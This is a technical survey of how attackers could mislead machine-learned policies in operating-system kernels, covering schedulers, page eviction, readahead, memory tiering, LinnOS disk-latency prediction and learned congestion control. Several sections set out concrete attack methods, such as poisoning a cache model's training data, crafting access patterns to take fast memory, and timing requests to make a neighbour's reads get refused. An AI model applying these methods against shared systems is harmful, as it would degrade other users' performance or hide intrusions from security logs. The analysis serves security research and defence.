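Permission checks are also of little use when the learned policy itself has the permission. *SmartOS* (Goodarzy, Nazari and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning program that runs outside the Linux kernel, tries to work out which applications matter most to the user, and raises their priority for processor time, memory, disk and network. It gives them the highest processor priority Linux offers ordinary tasks, which a process without administrator rights normally cannot give itself. Its inputs include whether an application is in the foreground and whether it plays audio or video. A malicious program could play silent audio to look important.

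SmartOS learns from the user's feedback, which would be harder for a program to fake. But it needed 400 pieces of feedback to learn the best settings for four test scenarios, and a malicious program could benefit while SmartOS was still learning. A script supplied the feedback in these tests, and Goodarzy and colleagues do not discuss malicious programs.

### Moving tasks between cores

On a machine with several cores, Linux keeps a separate queue of tasks for each core. From time to time, an underused core pulls tasks from the busiest one. Before moving a task, the kernel checks whether any hard condition forbids the move, then estimates whether the move would do more harm than good. A task that changes cores leaves behind the data in its old core's cache. On large machines, where each group of cores has its own bank of memory, called a memory node, the task may also end up far from its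 data in memory.

Chen and colleagues replaced that estimate with a small neural network and kept the hard conditions. The network took 15 input features and had one hidden layer of ten nodes and a single output. They recorded 500,000 of the kernel's decisions while a stress-testing program loaded the machine to roughly 50%, 100% and 200% of its capacity, then trained the network offline to imitate them. Its decisions matched the kernel's in 99.24% of the cases held back for testing. With the network, load balancing took 13% longer on average, 16.4 microseconds instead of 14.5.

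The accuracy figure measures agreement with the old rule under loads from the same stress tester, so it does not show how the network would behave under a load that an attacker designed.

The 15 features come from nine recorded items. The table lists how an ordinary process might change each one. It is based on reasoning about how Linux works, not on an experiment.

| Recorded item | How a process might change it | Whose moves it affects |
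|---|---|---|
| Whether the target core is idle | Run or stop work there | Any task's |
| Load on the two cores | Run heavier or lighter work | Any task's |
| Length of the two queues | Start or stop threads | Any task's |
| Number of tasks that prefer the source core | Keep tasks there that use nearby memory | Any task's |
| Number of failed balancing attempts | Possibly, fill a core with tasks that cannot move | Any task's |
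| Time the task has run on its core | Run longer or sleep | Mainly its own |
| The task's preferred memory node | Use memory on a chosen node | Mainly its own |
| The task's memory faults on each node | Access memory in a chosen pattern | Mainly its own |
| Memory nodes of the two cores | Cannot change them, but can choose its own cores | Mainly its own |

Five of the nine items describe the state of the cores, which all tasks share. An attacker can therefore change the network's inputs for a victim's task without interfering with that task directly. Conventional load balancing is exposed in the same way, since the kernel's own rule uses much of the same information.

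A needless move slows a task while it refills the cache, and its memory access stays slower for as long as it is on the wrong node. A wrong refusal to move a task can do more harm. Suppose one core has ten tasks that are always ready to run and another has only the attacker's task. If the network keeps refusing to move anything, each of the ten tasks gets 10% of a core and the attacker's task gets 100%, even though each core's queue is fair on its own and no task starves. If the eleven tasks shared the two cores evenly, each would get about 18% of a core. The kernel regularly retries moving tasks, so the attacker would have to keep misleading the network to maintain the imbalance.

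A model that imitated the existing rule perfectly would be no easier to mislead than the rule itself. The added risk comes from the cases where the two differ. These were fewer than one in a hundred in the tests, but an attacker would look for them. Chen and colleagues meant imitation only as a first step, and planned to add data on competition for hardware and then train the model to outperform Linux. *Improve load balancing with machine learning techniques based on the sched_ext framework* (Huang, 2025), a conference talk, reported that a learned load balancer had beaten the current default scheduler on certain workloads. Once a model is meant to outperform the old rule, a disagreement between them may be an improvement or a mistake, and comparing the two no longer shows which.

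### Aegis, a scheduler designed with an attacker in mind

*Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025) presents Venus (originally called Aegis), a learned scheduler, as a defence against attackers who flood the security log to hide other activity. In the paper's demonstration, an attacker used just five threads to scan a system directory, which produced events faster than the logging program could record them. Meanwhile, the attacker archived a secret folder, uploaded it to a remote server and replaced a maintenance script with a malicious one, and the log missed nearly all of these actions.

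To hold back the processes that fill the log, Aegis has one primary queue and three restricted ones, and its neural network assigns each task to a queue. Each restricted queue has a waiting time. If *t* is the time since the scheduler last served a queue and *T* is that queue's waiting time, the scheduler computes

h = t ÷ T

and serves the restricted queue with the highest *h*, provided that *h* is at least 1 and the queue is not empty. It turns to the primary queue only if no restricted queue qualifies.

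In the heaviest file-searching test, the logging program Sysdig lost 39% of events under the default Linux scheduler and 98.5% under LAVD. Under Aegis, no events were lost in any of the main tests. Scheduling took 0.82% of processor time on average.

Mao and colleagues prove that tasks in the restricted queues cannot starve, whatever the network decides. Compared with a scheduler that simply gives each task a turn, the slowdown for the lowest queue is at most

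N × (longest waiting time ÷ shortest waiting time),

where *N* is the number of queues. This is a real guarantee, but a loose one. One of the tested configurations had four queues, with waiting times from 100 to 500,000 nanoseconds, which gives a limit of 20,000. A job that normally takes one second could take five and a half hours without breaking it. The slowdowns in practice were far smaller, reaching 16.75 times in one deliberately unfavourable setting.

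The proof also leaves out the primary queue, where well-behaved tasks are supposed to go. In the worst case it considers, a single core gives out time slices longer than every waiting time, so every restricted queue qualifies again whenever a slice ends. Under the published rule, an attacker who always kept a task ready in one of these queues could shut out the primary queue completely. The worst-case experiments did not test this because they filled only the restricted queues. sched_ext's check for stalled tasks should eventually be triggered.

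Aegis assumes an attacker who overloads the log, and its threat model treats the scheduler as trusted. If an attacker misled the neural network into classifying a process as harmless, a flood of events from that process would reopen the gap in the log. Evidence of a break-in could then disappear, which could be worse than lost speed. The 2007 attack had no comparable effect on security records.

The attacker might not need a large gap, because the reward used in training penalizes every lost event equally, a limitation that Mao and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty for losing ten events out of a million is only 0.00001, even if those ten record the launch of a malicious program.

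Other programs can lose processor time even when the network works as intended. With log-flooding programs in the background, the encryption software OpenSSL got up to 39% more processor time than under the default scheduler. But in three tests the compression program 7-Zip and the web framework Django, which produce few log events, got 14% to 45% less. Mao and colleagues explain that the scheduler was letting the flooding programs finish sooner. A user might therefore slow down a neighbour's programs by running a heavy program, without studying the network.

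Mao and colleagues also built a version without a neural network, which keeps the same queues but assigns each task by applying simple thresholds to its number of recent system calls. They tuned the thresholds on the test workloads, which gave this version an advantage. It avoided losing events in the stress tests. The neural network was 12.24% faster than the threshold version on average with Sysdig, but only 0.79% faster with the other logging program, eAudit. An administrator using eAudit could therefore choose a rule that anyone can read and check, and lose less than 1% in speed.

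## What can a misled model do to memory management?

Losing a page of memory can delay a program far more than losing a turn on the processor. Reading from memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while reading from a solid-state drive takes roughly a hundred microseconds. The kernel chooses which pages to evict. It also guesses how much of a file a program is about to read and fetches that much early, which is called readahead or prefetching. On servers with two kinds of memory, it guesses which pages should go in the faster kind.

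A learned eviction model estimates whether a page will be used again soon, a readahead model estimates what a program will read next, and a placement model estimates how much a program would gain if the kernel moved a page to fast memory.

### Evicting other programs' pages

Zhang and Huang's attack would train the memory model to always evict other applications' pages. Nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a kernel. The nearest result comes from databases, where *Learned Systems Security* reports that poisoned data made a learned index use far more memory.

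For the attack to work, the same model must choose which pages to evict for both programs, and it must learn from the attacker's accesses. Memory must also be scarce enough to force the kernel to evict pages, and the model must be able to distinguish the attacker's pages from the victim's. This last condition is difficult to meet because LearnedCache has no feature that identifies a process, so it cannot learn the rule "evict everyone else's pages". The attacker would have to train it to treat pages with the victim's access pattern as not worth keeping.

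Suppose the victim reads each of its pages every two seconds. The attacker could read its own pages a few times at the same interval and then abandon them. Qi labels each training example by whether a program used the page again within a set time after its next eviction, and for the abandoned pages the answer is no. The simpler of Qi's two policies usually keeps a page if its score is above zero, which corresponds to an estimated chance of reuse above 50%. If the attacker's and the victim's pages fall into the same ranges on all nine features, that estimate is roughly

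p = V ÷ (V + A),

where *V* is the number of the victim's examples, all reused, and *A* is the number of the attacker's, none reused. The attacker therefore needs more examples than the victim.

After a wrong eviction, the victim soon reads the page back, which is evidence that the eviction was a mistake. But a victim waiting for the disk makes fewer accesses, so it supplies fewer of these corrections. An outside program could not have interfered in Qi's own tests, because Qi trained the model offline and restricted the policy to one directory and one group of processes.

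An attacker might also mislead the model without retraining it. Three of LearnedCache's nine features describe how recently or how often programs used the whole file. A process could therefore reread one page of a large file to make the file's other pages look more useful to the model. Under "least recently used", rereading one page does not help the others. Whether this would change any evictions depends on the model's weights, and Qi did not test it.

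### A worked example, with and without learning

In a hypothetical example, memory has 100 frames, each holding one page, and a victim loops over 60 pages. When the victim runs alone, all its pages are in memory after the first round. An attacker then makes its own pages look likely to be reused and holds 70 frames, which leaves the victim 30.

If the kernel manages those 30 frames by "least recently used", the victim gets no hits, meaning that it never finds a page in memory. Before it returns to a page it reads 59 others, which push that page out. The best possible rule would hold on to some pages and sacrifice the rest. One frame always contains the page just read, and the other 29 contain some of the remaining 59 pages, so in the long run

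hit rate = (30 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1) = 29/59 ≈ 49%.

If a hit takes 1 microsecond and a miss takes 100, one loop takes 60 microseconds without the attacker. With the attacker, it takes about 3,080 microseconds under the best rule and 6,000 under "least recently used".

An attacker can do much of this to a conventional kernel. If the kernel applies "least recently used" to all 100 frames, a victim's page stays in memory only if programs touch fewer than 100 other pages before the victim returns to it. The victim touches 59 other pages itself, so an attacker that touches 41 different pages during each of the victim's loops reduces the victim's hits to zero. If the attacker goes through its 41 pages at least twice per loop, they stay in memory and the attacker hardly needs the disk. Linux's rules are more complicated, but attackers do evict pages from its cache. Slides by Neela, *Side-Channel Attacks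 on the Page Cache*, list eviction among four basic operations for an attack by one local user on another. *Eviction Notice*, a paper on such attacks, credits Gruss and colleagues with the first one on an operating system's page cache.

A learned model could even help the victim here. The attacker's 41 pages leave 59 frames for the victim, and the best page-replacement rule would give it a hit rate of 58/59, or 98%. A model that recognised the victim's loop might come close to that.

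Learning may add to the harm by making an attack easier and longer-lasting. Under "least recently used", the attacker must touch all its pages in every round, and the victim recovers within about one loop once the attacker stops. Sixteen quick reads of a page count no more than one under that rule, but in LearnedCache they could raise the page's usage score to about 16. The score would then take three seconds to fall to 2, the level of a page that some process reads every second. The burst might count for less in practice, because the kernel function that Qi monitors records only a sample of accesses. A hand-written rule that counts accesses is also vulnerable to such bursts, but a poisoned model keeps its bad weights until somebody retrains it. Theorists have designed caching algorithms that provably limit the damage from bad predictions, but Qi's policies have no such guarantee.

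Attackers could also exploit the time the model takes to run. Qi's more accurate policy scores 10 to 40 times as many pages as it needs to evict. Qi found that memory was so tight on the Twitter workloads that this overhead made the policy unusable. A process could create similar memory pressure by reading through very large files.

### Fetching the wrong data early

If the kernel fetches too little of a file, the program has to wait for the disk, but fetching too much fills memory with useless pages. *KML* (Akgun, Aydin and colleagues, 2021), a successor to KMLib, used a small neural network to choose how much Linux fetches. The study remains one of the few tests on a real kernel in which programs shared a learned memory policy.

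Once a second, KML summarises recent file accesses and sorts them into one of four types, such as random or sequential reading. It then applies the readahead amount that worked best for that type in earlier experiments. Throughput rose by up to 2.3 times.

Akgun and colleagues also ran two databases on one drive, one reading sequentially and the other randomly. When KML set a single amount for the whole drive, the sequential database slowed down significantly, because the model treated the mixture as random. This happened without an attack, since the second database's reads changed the data the model used for the first. Setting the amount separately for each file helped both databases. This required about 135 predictions a second, one per open file, which took 1.7 milliseconds in total. That time grows with the number of open files, so an attacker could increase it by opening many.

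The network relied most on the average distance between successive accesses, and a few distant reads can distort an average. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 reads move through a file one page at a time, and the other 10 are an attacker's isolated reads 100,000 pages away. Each distant read creates two long jumps, one there and one back, so the average distance rises from 1 page to about 2,000. KML considered only the database's files, so an attacker would have had to make these reads through the database.

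The opposite mistake, reading too far ahead, wastes memory. The largest readahead that Akgun and colleagues tried was 1,024 disk sectors, or 128 pages. If an attacker's sequential reading led the model to choose that size for a victim program that reads single pages at random, each read could bring in 127 useless pages. At 1,000 such reads a second, about 520 megabytes of unneeded data would enter memory every second and push out other programs' pages as well as the victim's.

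Ordinary workloads have already caused large errors. On a standard set of database queries not used in its training, KML improved overall performance by 6%, but a wrong prediction by the network made one query 53% slower. A decision tree trained for the same job slowed sequential reading by 15% to 40% on a fast drive and by 36% to 73% on a slower one. In one run, the tree's predictions were mostly right for three minutes, then fluctuated, and were consistently wrong from about the tenth minute. KML's choices change what is in memory, which changes the model's next inputs. An attacker who triggered such an error might therefore not need to do anything more to sustain it.

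Akgun and colleagues acknowledge that loading an unverified model into the kernel creates new ways to attack it, and they were exploring digital signatures as a defense. A signature can show that nobody has replaced the model, but it doesn't protect the model against misleading file accesses.

Conventional readahead can also be very wasteful, which gives a good model some room for error. Qiu and colleagues tested a matrix calculation on which Linux's prefetcher was accurate 12.5% of the time and their decision tree 93%. The decision tree cut the running time from 31.7 to 13.9 seconds. An attacker would have to undo all of that improvement before the program ran slower than on ordinary Linux. Qiu and colleagues also suggest rate-limiting a policy that fetches too aggressively for one application, which would protect other programs' memory even if the predictions were wrong.

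### Taking the fast memory

Some servers now add cheaper memory through a connection called CXL. Reading from it takes roughly twice as long as reading from ordinary memory, or nearly three times as long under heavy load. The kernel tries to keep frequently used pages in fast memory and moves the others to slow memory. A misplaced page is still far quicker to reach than one on disk, so each mistake causes a much shorter delay than a wrong eviction.

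Linux can divide fast memory unfairly even without a learned model. *Equilibria* (Zhao, Gholkar and colleagues, 2026) studied servers at Meta that run several containers, which are isolated groups of processes. When one container used its memory twice as intensively as another, Linux eventually put all of the busier container's pages in fast memory but only about half of the other's. In another test, two containers behaved identically, but the one that started 30 seconds later had 28% lower throughput because the first had already taken the fast memory. A container that kept forcing pages to move between fast and slow memory reduced its neighbours' performance by 7%. The lack of a fairness mechanism reduced the performance of one of Meta's production caches by up to 65%.

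Under the existing rules, an attacker can take fast memory just by using its own pages heavily. A learned policy tries to predict future use, so an attacker might only need to make its demand appear to be growing.

Ramaswamy and Chen (2026), in *xTier*, built a Linux policy for choosing which pages to move to fast memory. They record one application for 15 minutes and train a neural network offline to rank the application's pages by how much they would benefit from the move. The most influential of the network's 32 inputs describe how the number of accesses to a page changes over short periods. A program could read its pages slightly more often in each period than in the last, then stop once the kernel had moved them. The kernel would then have wasted the time it spent scoring and moving them, about 53 microseconds per page.

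xTier currently manages only one application at a time, so one program cannot use it to take another's memory. A version shared by several programs would need care, because xTier moves only the pages that score highest compared with the others. Suppose it accepts the top 100 pages in each period and a victim has 100 good candidates. If an attacker adds 300 pages with the same range of scores, the victim gets about 25 places. If all the attacker's pages score higher, it gets none.

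xTier also limits how often a page can move and how much fast memory it fills. These limits restrict most of the damage from bad scores to poor placement, and they matter a great deal. When Ramaswamy and Chen removed the filters and limits, the test workload did not finish within the allotted time, whether the learned model or a simple count of accesses ranked the pages.

xTier does not use learning to decide which pages to move back to slow memory. About once a second, it checks up to 50,000 page entries and moves back the pages that the program has not touched since the last check. If a shared version kept this rule, a process could hold a gigabyte of fast memory by touching each page about once every five seconds. At a tenth of a microsecond per touch, this would take less than 1% of one processor core.

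In the closest published test to an attack, a program suddenly switched from its busy pages to a different set. xTier began to recover within seconds and eventually had 94% of the new set in fast memory. The conventional systems Memtis, TPP and FreqTier made little progress for 60, 131 and 216 seconds respectively, then reached 55%, 74% and 30%. Learning did not make xTier slow to adapt in this test, but the switch exposed its model to little unfamiliar behaviour, because the program used the new pages much as it had used the old ones and the model never receives a page's address. Ramaswamy and Chen did not test a program designed to mislead the model.

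A guaranteed share of memory would limit the harm however wrong the predictions were. In Equilibria, which Meta is deploying across its servers, an administrator can reserve fast memory for each container. When fast memory is full, the kernel considers moving out this fraction of a container's pages:

(pages held − pages guaranteed) ÷ pages held.

If the 100 frames in the earlier example were fast memory, with 60 guaranteed to the victim and 40 to the attacker, the attacker's 70 pages would exceed its share by 30. The kernel would consider 30/70, or 43%, of the attacker's pages for removal and none of the victim's. The victim would gradually get its 60 frames back. This protection works only if the two programs run in separate containers and someone decides in advance how much memory each needs.

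## What can a misled model do to storage and network traffic?

When the kernel evicts a page too early, the program has to read it back from a drive, and the wait depends on what else the drive is doing. Flash drives answer most reads quickly, but they also have to empty their write buffers and move data to free space for new writes (garbage collection). A read that arrives during this work can take many times longer. *LinnOS* (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020) reports that this happens to between 1% and 25% of reads, depending on the drive.

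The kernel gets no warning of this maintenance. But many storage systems keep three copies of their data on different drives, so if the kernel could predict that a read would be slow on one drive, the read could go to another. LinnOS is a modified Linux kernel that makes this prediction for each read, and LAKE's disk-latency predictor comes from it. LinnOS is no longer current, but its published design is detailed enough to work out how a hostile program could interfere.

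### How LinnOS accepts or refuses a read

An application marks a read as urgent with a one-bit flag. Before the read reaches the drive, a small neural network labels it fast or slow. The kernel sends a read labeled fast to the drive. It refuses one labeled slow and returns an error code, and the application tries another drive that holds a copy. The application leaves the flag off its last attempt, so the kernel always sends that read to the drive.

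The network's inputs are

- the number of 4-kilobyte pages waiting for the drive, including the new request;
- the time that each of the last four completed requests took;
- the number of pages that were waiting when each of those four requests arrived.

The kernel splits these numbers into decimal digits, three for a queue length and four for a time in microseconds, so 240 microseconds becomes 0, 2, 4, 0. Five queue lengths and four times make 5 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 31 inputs. The inputs feed 256 hidden units, which feed two outputs, one for each label.

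A program outside the kernel records about an hour of busy traffic from the live workload, uses the distribution of response times to set the threshold between fast and slow responses, and trains the network offline on the recording. It then converts the weights to integers and loads them into the kernel. Each drive gets its own threshold and weights, and every process that uses the drive shares them.

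Hao and colleagues tested LinnOS on recorded workloads from Microsoft's servers. It labelled 87% to 97% of requests correctly, and each prediction took 4 to 6 microseconds. The usual remedy for slow reads is hedging, which sends a second copy of a read if the first has taken longer than, say, 95% of reads. LinnOS combined with hedging cut average read times by 9.6% to 79.6% compared with hedging alone.

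### Timing requests to change a neighbour's prediction

Of LinnOS's 31 inputs, 28 describe the last four requests, regardless of which program made them. What follows is an inference from the design, since Hao and colleagues did not run LinnOS against a hostile program.

An attacker first has to fill the history of four recent requests with its own. If requests finish in random order and the attacker makes a share *f* of them, the chance of this is *f*⁴, which is 6% when the attacker makes half of the requests and 66% when it makes 90%. The lightest test workload averaged 113 requests a second, so an attacker would need about 1,000 a second to reach 90%, which a flash drive can handle easily. The busiest averaged 13,000, so the attacker would need about 120,000, which would strain the drive so badly that misleading the model would add little. An attacker who could guess when the victim's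 reads were coming would need fewer requests, sent in bursts just before those reads.

The history must also be misleading, which means the attacker's requests must be slow for a reason that does not apply to the victim's. If the drive really is overloaded, refusing the victim's read helps the victim.

An attacker can exploit the drive's internal layout. A flash drive contains many memory chips, connected through separate channels, and requests delay each other when they need the same chip or channel. Suppose the threshold for a slow request is one millisecond, and the attacker sends 20 single-page reads to one chip, which takes 0.1 milliseconds for each. The last four finish between 1.7 and 2 milliseconds after being sent. At most 20 pages were waiting, no more than a single 80-kilobyte read would add. The network should learn to associate slow requests and a short queue with internal maintenance,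 so it may well refuse the victim's next read. But on a drive with 32 channels, a read from a random position has a 31 in 32 chance of using a different channel from the attacker's, so it would probably have been fast.

The position of the data would help separate the two cases. KMLib's deadline predictor used it, but Hao and colleagues left it out because they reasoned that drives spread data evenly and that batches of requests rarely hit a single chip in practice. That is a fair assumption about ordinary workloads, but an attacker can deliberately send batches of requests to one chip. A much larger experimental network that included positions was 8% to 12% more accurate on some workloads, but it took 1,670 microseconds longer per prediction, far more than a normal flash read takes. An attacker would still have to time many pairs of reads to find out which of its pages share a chip, because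 the drive hides its layout.

### A read sent to a slow drive

Hao and colleagues call it a false submit when LinnOS accepts a read that turns out to be slow. An attacker could cause false submits by making a busy drive look idle. Writes could help do this because a drive usually buffers a write and reports it complete at once, even while maintenance is delaying reads. If the history counts writes, as the published description suggests, a program that writes steadily could create maintenance work while filling the history with quick completions.

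This trick may not work well. Writes made up 68% to 83% of the requests in the test workloads, so the network has already trained on many histories full of quick writes and may give them little weight.

The harm from a false submit is also limited, because ordinary Linux would have sent the same read to the same slow drive. The victim loses the benefit of LinnOS and a few microseconds of prediction time, but little else. Hedging limits the damage further, because the application sends a second copy of the read to another drive if the first takes too long. But an attacker who caused many false submits would trigger many of these copies, which add load. When Hao and colleagues duplicated every read from the start, performance was mostly worse than with no remedy.

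### A read refused without need

A needless refusal causes little delay by itself, since failing over to another drive took 15 microseconds in the tests, including the prediction. Hao and colleagues therefore penalised false submits more heavily in training, so that the network would err towards refusing. The rate of false submits fell from 1.3–10.8% to 0.7–5.7%, while needless refusals rose to 2.8–9.7%. The heavier penalty is sensible for normal use, but it also makes the network easier to push towards refusing.

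When a drive's model refuses a read, the read goes to another drive that holds the same data. Suppose that three drives hold copies of the same data and each normally receives 1,000 urgent reads a second. If an attacker gets the first drive's model to refuse everything, the other two drives receive 1,500 each. If the first two drives both refuse everything, the third receives all 3,000, at least until its own model begins to refuse some. If all three refuse everything, each read is refused twice and then goes to the last drive on the list, whatever state that drive is in. The victim's read is then delayed by 30 microseconds without the benefit of a useful prediction.

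The case for tolerating refusals rests on the drives being slow at different times. If each is slow 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three are slow together

0.2³ = 0.008,

or 0.8% of the time. An attacker with access to all three could change both the figure and the independence. If heavy writing made each drive slow 60% of the time, the result would be 0.6³, or about 22%, and it would be higher still if the attacker wrote to all of them at once.

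The attacker could also benefit, because each refusal sends a competitor's read elsewhere and leaves more of the drive for the attacker. LinnOS refuses only reads that carry the flag, so the attacker's program can avoid refusals by never setting it. This seems a more plausible motive than sabotage. Ordinary Linux doesn't refuse reads based on a prediction, so an attacker couldn't gain this advantage there.

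Administrators would have difficulty noticing needless refusals, because a refused read never reaches the drive, so nobody can tell whether it would have been fast. Hao and colleagues could measure needless refusals only by replaying recorded data afterwards. Any check on a running system has the same limit, including a guardrail that researchers later added to LinnOS, unless the kernel sometimes sends a refused read to the drive anyway and times it.

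Machine learning is only part of the cause of this weakness. Hao and colleagues wrote a conventional rule for comparison, using the same four-request history. It treats the drive as busy if a recent request was slow while the queue was shorter than usual, and then refuses reads until the queue is very short. One well-timed slow request could trigger that rule, whereas the neural network might need several.

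### When the workload changes

LinnOS can retrain, but it does not learn continuously. Every few hours it records new traffic, and if the best threshold has moved by five percentiles, it trains a new model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. On the Microsoft workloads, with an hour of recorded data, the threshold stayed within that limit for the next 15 hours, so frequent retraining was unnecessary.

Hao and colleagues describe two errors that can occur when retraining comes too late. If the right threshold rises from 5 to 10 milliseconds, the old model rejects reads that it should now accept. If it falls from 5 to 3, the old model accepts reads that another drive would serve faster. The researchers had ordinary changes in mind, but an attacker could cause the second error deliberately by poisoning the retraining data. A program that wrote heavily while that data is being recorded might raise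 the threshold to 10 milliseconds and then stop writing. The new model would classify reads of 5 to 10 milliseconds as fast until the next retraining, hours later.

Later work has tried to make such predictors more dependable. Heimdall (2025), which Kurniawan describes in a University of Chicago dissertation, also decides whether a drive should accept a request or send it elsewhere. Kurniawan argues that storage researchers have used only part of what machine learning offers, and that the steps they neglect include careful labelling and filtering out noisy data. The dissertation also treats retraining over longer deployments as a separate problem. Better labels should reduce ordinary mistakes but would not necessarily stop an attacker, because the attacker's requests really are slow and so are labelled correctly. Noise filtering might remove a few odd requests, but a steady stream of them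 would look like part of the workload.

The problem also depends on how much of a drive the programs share. *FleetIO* (Sun, Reidys and colleagues, 2025) uses several cooperating learning agents to manage flash storage for cloud customers. The paper describes a long-standing conflict. When customers share hardware and only software separates them, some requests become very slow, but giving each customer separate hardware leaves much of it idle. Separate hardware would also stop one customer's requests from entering another's history, but a cloud company would have to accept the unused capacity.

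### Learned congestion control

To mislead LinnOS, an attacker needs to run a program on the machine. A networking model gets some of its data from other computers, so an attacker may not need an account on the machine.

A computer sending data over the internet shares the path with other senders and cannot know how much capacity it has. The kernel's congestion controller therefore sets a limit, called the congestion window, on how much unacknowledged data can be in transit. A window that is too small wastes capacity, while one that is too large makes packets queue along the path, which adds delay and eventually causes losses. Among hand-written controllers, Cubic shrinks the window when packets are lost, and Vegas reacts when they start to take longer.

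Learned controllers use a trained model to choose the window. Orca adds a neural network to a conventional controller and adjusts the window at regular intervals. Canopy builds on Orca and uses formal verification during training. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, give the reward that both networks learn to maximise:

reward = (throughput − λ × loss rate) ÷ highest bandwidth × D,

where λ sets the penalty for lost packets and

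D = min(1, γ × shortest round trip ÷ current round trip).

A round trip is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and γ allows for a small delay without penalty. Suppose γ is 1.25, the shortest round trip so far is 20 milliseconds and the current one is 30. D is then 0.83, a sign of mild congestion. If the controller wrongly recorded the shortest round trip as 30 milliseconds, D would be 1 and the path would look clear. If it recorded 10 milliseconds, D would be 0.42 and the path would look badly congested. The trained network receives the shortest round trip as an input and has learned to act on it, although it does not calculate this reward when it runs.

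A receiver can affect these measurements by delaying its acknowledgements, other senders can do so by filling the queues, and anyone who controls a router on the path can do so by delaying or dropping packets. But the controller measures each connection separately, so another program cannot simply fill the controller's history, as it could with LinnOS. It would have to interfere with the traffic itself.

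*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on PCC, a protocol that sets its sending rate by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate and moving towards the better one. An attacker on the network path could drop just enough packets during the better trial to make the two rates look equally good. PCC would then repeat the trials with larger steps, up to 5% either way, and never settle on a rate.

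A 5% swing does little harm to one connection. Meier and colleagues were more concerned about many connections to the same destination. If a thousand connections of 10 megabits per second each rose and fell together, their total would swing by 500 megabits per second. If they moved independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical swing would be about 16 megabits per second. The attack therefore depends on keeping the connections in step. Meier and colleagues argued from PCC's design and gave no measurements.

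### Searching for the worst network conditions

Also in 2019, Gilad, Jay and colleagues trained a program to find network conditions in which a protocol did badly even though a good result was possible (*Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*). They applied it to video streaming and congestion control and used the conditions it found to make learned protocols more robust.

Hand-written controllers fail such tests too. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to working code and found a weakness in all 17 TCP congestion controllers in a Linux kernel. Its program varied bandwidth between 1 and 100 megabits per second and delay between 5 and 100 milliseconds, kept the most damaging patterns and recombined them. Under the worst patterns in one set of tests, throughput was below what the link allowed by 46% for Cubic, 79% for Google's BBR and 85% for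 Vegas. In one case, the delay stayed high for about a second and then dropped suddenly, so packets arrived out of order. This triggered a Linux bug that made BBR stop sending for a while.

Chen and colleagues compared learned and hand-written controllers by sending real packets over an emulated link and training a separate adversary against each controller. A controller can use less bandwidth because it is deliberately keeping queues short, which isn't a failure. They therefore reduced the adversary's reward whenever the queueing delay fell below the controller's normal level.

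In one experiment, the adversary falsified the shortest round-trip time by up to 50% in either direction. The share of available bandwidth used fell from 81% to 74% for Orca, from 94% to 92% for Canopy, from 81% to 67% for BBR, and from 71% to 60% for Vegas. With errors of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues did not intend this as a realistic attack, since it requires control over the measurement.

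In the other experiment, the adversary changed only the link's bandwidth, which had to stay between 1 and 96 megabits per second and could not vary too sharply on average. The table compares the most damaging pattern for each controller to random changes within the same limits.

| Controller | Type | Bandwidth used, random changes | Bandwidth used, worst pattern | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
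| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 |
| Illinois | Hand-written | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 |
| Cubic | Hand-written | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 |
| TCP LP | Hand-written | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 |

The learned controllers lost less than the ones with fixed rules. Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers changed the window much more sharply and followed the bandwidth more closely, while the fixed rules were slow to react. TCP LP did worst because it is meant for background traffic and backs off at early signs of delay. These results are good evidence that a learned controller isn't necessarily easier to mislead than a hand-written one, although Chen and colleagues tested only two learned controllers, and Canopy's training was designed to make it robust.

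Besides the effect on bandwidth, queueing delay increased for both types of algorithm. Orca's delay rose from 13 to 62 milliseconds under the pattern designed against it, which people would notice in a video call. Cubic's delay rose from 12 to 44 milliseconds under its own adversarial pattern.

An attacker might not need to know which controller the victim uses. Four of the six controllers did worst under a pattern that an adversary had developed against a different controller. But the adversary in these experiments had complete control of the link, and Chen and colleagues do not assume a deliberate attacker. Someone who runs a router could impose such a pattern directly. Another user of the link would have to create it by sending traffic, which takes bandwidth from the victim anyway. Suppose this traffic leaves the victim an average of 48 of the link's 96 megabits per second. Based on the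 table, Orca would use about 46 of those 48 under random changes and 40 under the worst pattern. The attacker's traffic would therefore take 48 megabits per second from the victim, and misleading the controller would reduce its throughput by about 6 more.

Orca also improved when Chen and colleagues continued training it with the damaging patterns mixed in one time in five. Its bandwidth use under the pattern designed against it rose from 85% to 92%. On ordinary simulated workloads, it used about as much bandwidth as before, but its average queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

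## Which attacks of this kind have been carried out on working systems?

In the congestion-control experiments, an adversary searched for conditions that would defeat a learned policy. Similar work on the rest of the kernel is hard to find. A search of research papers and the web in December 2026 found no published attack on a learned policy in a running kernel. The search did not cover learned schedulers that assign jobs across a data centre.

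The lack of attacks is only weak evidence that these policies are safe. No mainstream operating system is known to ship such a policy, so attackers have little to gain, and prototype developers mostly test for speed. Qi, for example, ranks as the most important open questions whether a model trained on one part of a workload keeps working on the rest and whether the method suits other parts of the kernel.

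Some developers do discuss security risks. *Neural Memory Orchestration* (2026) presents Overseer, a system for Linux that predicts which pages a program will need next. Its model runs on separate hardware and sends predictions to the kernel over a network. The paper describes protection against malicious prediction packets as an unsolved problem. An attacker who could forge these packets could send false predictions to the kernel without having to mislead the model.

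### The nearest test on a running kernel

The nearest thing to an attack is a stress test of Venus, the learned scheduler that protects a security log. Mao and colleagues ran a program that made system calls in a loop, as an attacker might to hide other activity, and gradually raised the rate. Under the default Linux scheduler, the logging program Sysdig began to lose events at about 4.0 million per second. It began to lose them at 3.5 million under LAVD and 3.1 million under Rusty, two hand-written alternatives. Under Venus, the event rate levelled off at 3.96 million per second and Sysdig lost none.

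Much of the design's success comes from its conventional part. The version with simple thresholds instead of a neural network also lost no events, although it levelled off at 3.55 million. When Mao and colleagues weakened the queues around the network, it lost up to 60% of events in tests with only one restricted queue, and up to 69% with shorter waiting times. Training had appeared to succeed in both cases.

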